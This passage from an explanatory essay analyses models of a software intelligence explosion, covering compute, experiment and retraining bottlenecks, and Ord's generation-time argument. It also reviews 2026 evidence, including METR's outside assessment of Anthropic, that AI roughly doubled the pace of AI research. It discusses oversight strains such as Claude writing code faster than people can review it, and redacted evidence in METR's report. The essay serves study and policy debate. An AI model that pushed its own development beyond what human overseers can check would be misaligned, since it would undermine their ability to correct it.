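Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments, not computing power as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. A sceptic could answer that the best models improve too, so experiments near their size still need just as much computing power. Whitfill and Wu build this into their frontier version. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of possible frontier experiments has fallen sharply over the past decade. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he says it hasn't.

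This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from smaller experiments. But the largest training runs were also growing during that progress, and in a software explosion they would stop growing. Forethought's article on data bottlenecks accepts that some algorithms help more at larger scales. If holding training compute constant would halve the rate of progress, it would also halve the returns ratio. The article says this could "very plausibly block" a software explosion. Thinking harder about experiments would not remove this obstacle, although more chips would.

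Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He relies partly on his judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below ten times the current speed is implausible, but he concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He also says that the exact value within his range makes little difference early in an explosion, which is true for a tenfold increase in research labour but less so for a thousandfold one. In his model, a thousand times as much labour makes progress about 32 times as fast with an elasticity of 1, but only about ten times as fast with 0.83. With a hundred thousand times as much labour, the figures are 316 and 20.

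Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) by a factor of 100,000 in less than a year. The need for experiments is probably a structural obstacle, because nobody can work out every result by thought alone. The shortage of chips to run them on isn't structural, but it could still stop an explosion that has to happen before more chips arrive.

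### Training each new model

Even with plenty of chips, a company can't benefit from most improvements to training until it has trained a new model. Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) puts the length of a leading training run at about three months. It argues that retraining would delay acceleration but not prevent it, because better algorithms can also shorten training.

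On his central estimate, software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company must also halve the training time, which it can do by using one more doubling to train an equally good model with half the computation, instead of a better model with the same amount. The cycle therefore becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, about 20% more. In a much more explosive case, where research speed doubles with every doubling of software efficiency, retraining raises the doublings needed from one to two.

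Davidson also simulated a sudden start, in which AI takes over research while training runs are still long and software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. The table shows how many months pass before capabilities become infinite in the model.

| Software doublings needed to double research speed | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
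|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In the simulation, retraining makes the explosion take between two and three and a half times as long, a much bigger effect than the 20% from the simpler calculation. The simpler calculation assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, whereas the simulation starts with long ones. The actual delay could be smaller, because companies can improve a model's tools, fine-tune it or make it cheaper to run without training a new one.

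The figures in the last two columns also depend on training times that shrink towards zero. Halving the computation halves the time only if the company can still spread the work efficiently across its chips, but some steps have to wait for others. If training times stopped falling at a week, or even a minute, capabilities in those cases could never become infinite.

### Generation time

Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can be singular. Most growth models treat feedback as continuous, so that even the smallest gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, an AI has to finish an improvement before anyone can use it to make another.

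In the earlier example with an exponent of 1.2, efficiency rises 3,125-fold in four years and becomes infinite after five. If improvements instead take effect only once every three months, efficiency rises about 200-fold in four years and 2,400-fold in five. It never becomes infinite, but it still grows faster than any exponential.

If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too. A fixed minimum therefore rules out singular growth, however large the gains from each round.

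Ord proves that in a loop with separate rounds, growth is singular exactly when the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition, because all of them together take one year. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but they don't meet it because their sum is infinite.

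Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the lengths of the rounds shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each round multiplies the AI's score, A, by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, the score has 620 digits after four rounds, but it doesn't reach infinity in finite time. In his other example, the gains are only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but the nth round has length 1/n^1.01, so the rounds shrink very slightly faster than in the first example. This growth is singular, and if the first round takes a month, the score becomes infinite after about 8.4 years.

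The second case also shows how unrealistic singular growth can be. Halfway to the asymptote, the score has risen by only about 69 points, but the AI has completed about 7 × 10²⁹ rounds, more than any physical process could complete in four years.

A falling doubling time is not a sign of singular growth either. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first four multiply a capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from three months to less than two weeks within a year, and it would keep falling towards zero if the pattern continued. But there are still only four rounds a year, so the capability never becomes infinite.

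In Chalmers's example of machines that double in speed, speed grows to infinity in a finite time because each generation takes half as long as the last. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that a weaker speed-up would be enough. If the first generation takes two years and the nth is n² times as fast as the first, infinitely many generations fit into about 3.3 years. Ord considers it highly unlikely that real generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero.

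AI development contains many improvement loops, some much faster than others. An AI can revise its own instructions and tools in seconds, but improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing a successor to the technology that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of gains quickly if nothing else changes, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Progress would then depend on the slower loops.

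Suppose each round makes AI 30% more capable and takes three months, the shortest time possible. AI would be about 2.9 times as capable after one year and about 36,000 times as capable after ten. This is very fast but ordinary exponential growth, because the annual rate never rises. If the minimum were one month, AI would become about 23 times as capable each year, but that rate would also stay constant. If each round added a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth would be linear.

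A minimum generation time weakens Chalmers's argument much less than it weakens the models with an asymptote. If each round makes AI 30% more capable, AI needs 18 rounds to become a hundred times as capable, which would take four and a half years with the three-month minimum. At 10% a round, it needs 49 rounds, or a little over 12 years. Both times are well within the decades that Chalmers allows.

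### From human speed to a plateau

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might plausibly go through several phases:

- At first, people do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
- As AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter. The growth rate rises, so progress is faster than exponential.
- Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate.
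- Finally, AI approaches some ceiling on its abilities, and progress levels off.

If each round brings a 30% gain, shortening the rounds from a year to three months raises annual growth from 30% to 186%. While the rounds are getting shorter, a model with an asymptote might fit the data well. Extrapolating from it would give infinite capability at a definite date, but growth would stop accelerating before then because the rounds have a minimum length. AI might reach its ceiling before the rounds get that short, in which case there would be no period of fast, steady exponential growth.

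Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. These figures would show how much further the companies could shorten each round of improvement, which growth rates alone cannot show.

He also warns that progress can be dangerous without being singular, or even accelerating. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and changed nothing else, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in ten. Companies and governments would have about five weeks to respond to changes that would otherwise have taken a year. A tenfold speed-up is also the most that is possible in Thorstad's calculation when a tenth of the work stays slow.

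## How far AI speeds up its own development so far

The speed-ups measured so far are much smaller than tenfold. METR studied Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers use AI. The assessment drew on far more internal data than outsiders usually see. Nearly all the other figures come from the AI companies themselves.

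### What AI can do in AI research

AI has not reached a takeoff point of its own as long as people have to do part of the research. The part AI can do has grown quickly. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic calculated this figure from its own records and thinks it may be too low, because its tracking misses some of Claude's code. The figure also doesn't show who decided what to build.

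Anthropic also gives every new model the same programming test, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they are no reason to expect real training to speed up 52-fold. The comparison between models is more informative, though it covers only work with a fixed goal where success is measured by speed.

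In a more open-ended project, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

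Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion of the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and that of Mythos Preview in 64%. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

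Anthropic designed and ran all these tests itself. Outside researchers got a less impressive result. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

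According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), this was the second study from CRUX, a Princeton-based project that tests AI on long, messy tasks. In the first, an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store for about $1,000. Development took 45 minutes and cost $25 of that total. The CRUX researchers argue that ordinary benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI can do in practice, because they favour tasks that a computer can grade. Two research papers are a tiny sample, and authors may prefer their own way of answering a question. Still, in this test, unlike any of Anthropic's, experts from outside the AI companies judged the quality of the finished research.

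Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research AI does. It introduced an "R&D Automation Index", which uses a scale that Epoch AI developed. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

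Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic mentions the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Other companies therefore can't yet compare their figures with the 26%.

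In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this on its own measurements. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. The trade publication Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (also reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

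METR reached much the same view of Anthropic, where staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Good's loop therefore still needs people. But AI might cause an intelligence explosion, as Chan and colleagues define it, while people still choose the experiments.

### From more code to faster research

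Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the real gain. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that some of his colleagues disagree.

Kwa starts with a researcher who spent half their time on code before AI. In the simplest economic model, the researcher's output is the amount of code times the amount of everything else, each raised to the power of one half. If code increases eightfold and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.83.

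The table shows that this hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as choosing experiments or interpreting results.

| Elasticity of substitution between coding and other work | Increase in code written per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
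| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

With a low elasticity, researchers would move their time from coding to the work that was holding them up. They would have little time left for coding, so they would have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. With a high elasticity, they would spend almost all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up would explain the same increase. The two effects nearly cancel out, but only because the increase happens to be close to eightfold.

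The calculation also implies that if other work strictly limited what researchers could do with code, the amount of useful code could at most double, even if AI wrote it instantly. Researchers produced eight times as much code, so either the other work is not such a strict limit or much of the new code isn't useful.

Kwa thinks Anthropic's code may have grown partly because AI writes longer code. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they were allowed to use AI. Kwa's central estimate is that Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as wordy, which would make the real increase about 4.4-fold. When he also assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, researchers' output rises only about 1.8- to 2.1-fold. Some of the new code also has little value, such as the tools people at METR now build to visualize a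 project's tasks, which nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's overall guess is that AI coding agents make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

Staff give much higher figures. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By October, people using Anthropic's best unreleased model put the figure at around 12 times on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR considered the October answers very weak evidence because they came from informal, low-effort polls on Slack. METR has reason to distrust such answers, since developers in its 2025 trial believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

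Even accurate figures for individuals would overstate the effect on the company, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If researchers became 2.83 times as productive with the same computing power, research would go about 1.77 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. If they really were 12 times as productive, research would go nearly four times as fast, which is about double METR's estimate. The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, but Whitfill and Wu could not determine that elasticity.

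### Whether the pace has risen

If diminishing returns were strong enough, this extra labour would produce little extra progress. The public record seems to fit that pattern. The top score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose by 17 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 a year. AI's share of the coding grew hugely in that time, but the best released models improved at nearly the same rate as before. Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), pointing out that models' results on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat.

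The rise could be steady even if AI contributed to it. As with Moore's law, research effort may have to keep growing to maintain the pace, and AI may have supplied some of that growth. The public index also omits models that companies have built but not released, and METR's result depends partly on those.

Using Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that one could still argue from the released models alone that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a jump with Mythos. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that argument.

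Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. In April, it estimated in the system card (a document that companies publish with a new model) for Mythos Preview that AI's effect was well short of a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It gave higher figures in the cards for two later models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports how much METR's result changes when METR analyses the benchmarks differently.

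| Estimate of Anthropic's acceleration | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview system card | Well short of 2 times | Kwa |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Infobae |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times | Mowshowitz |
| METR, with other companies' models added | 1.4 times | Lorica |
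| METR, range across methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times, perhaps 1.3 or 3 | Infobae |

The first four rows don't all measure the same thing, although they look like a steady climb. The April figure covers only acceleration caused by AI, while METR's 1.9 covers acceleration from any cause. METR also had newer models to work with.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If this means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI Anthropic would have gone about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of about twice as fast.

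This is the best evidence so far against the strongest version of the diminishing-returns objection. METR's researchers had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. They expected diminishing returns and the need for ever more computing power to prevent one unless some other input grew remarkably, according to the German translation of their text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. AI labour seems to have grown enough to offset both constraints.

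The size of the effect is much less certain. The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are also the tasks that current training methods improve most, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 25% higher than its recorded pace before October 2025, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again very recently. Any such ratio also depends on the scale of the index.

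### How much outsiders could check

METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on staff and computing power, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers were unsure how to combine it.

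Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what is driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. His agreement is some reassurance that METR did not misread the data, but it isn't independent confirmation.

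METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR considered the report's staff survey weak evidence and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its November assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's higher estimate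 in this case is a reason not to dismiss Anthropic's figures as boasting.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", and called for companies to slow down. Whether he is right depends partly on how one defines the term. Ord uses it even when people still do almost all of the work, and in that sense recursive self-improvement has clearly started. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened.

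Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress levels off, AI makes research ever more efficient while people still set its direction, or AI takes over the research completely. It considers the first unlikely and thinks the evidence points to the second. It argues that most progress in AI comes from routine work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, so AI could keep speeding up research even if it never learned to choose good problems. In Tadepalli's model, this speedup is limited because the tasks left to people eventually determine the pace. Anthropic has already seen a mild case of this, with Claude now writing code faster than people can review it.

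Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's automation data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might nearly automate it by the end of that year.

Such dates depend heavily on the assumed growth curve. The share of work that Claude leads rose from at most 1% to 26% in six months. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach 100% in early 2028. If it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would reach 100% about two and a half months after August 2026. Neither curve is a good forecast, because real adoption usually slows as the easy tasks run out. Even at 100%, people would still supervise the work, because "leads" means AL4, not AL5.

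A doubled pace also doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. Suppose AI tripled the amount of useful research labour and progress became twice as fast. If ideas did not get much harder to find in the meantime, λ in Jones's equation would be about 0.63, because 3 to the power of 0.63 is about 2. But the doubling would provide almost no evidence about β, which determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0.4, the returns ratio would be about 1.6 and progress would keep accelerating. If β were 0.9, the ratio would be 0.7 and progress would gradually slow from its doubled pace unless something else kept adding to the research effort.

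Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula raises research input about 1.6-fold annually even with no change in labour. The pace at Anthropic could therefore keep rising with a returns ratio below 1, as long as the company can keep buying chips. That acceleration might still be dangerous, but it would depend on money and chip factories as well as on software.

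METR saw no evidence that a lack of algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Twelve months is also too short to test long-run objections such as Thorstad's.

Better measurements could narrow the dispute. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, found the existing evidence insufficient and too dependent on what companies chose to disclose. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of the data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how far companies have automated AI research. It proposes tracking, among other things, capital's share of research spending. If AI were replacing researchers'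 labour, companies should spend relatively more on computing and less on salaries. But they would do the same if they only wanted larger training runs, so this share would need to be interpreted alongside other measures.

To find out whether software alone can sustain the acceleration, researchers would need to know how fast algorithms improve with fixed computing power, and whether that rate rises as AI gets better. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', and check measures such as its automation index. McCandlish has also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its rate of progress.
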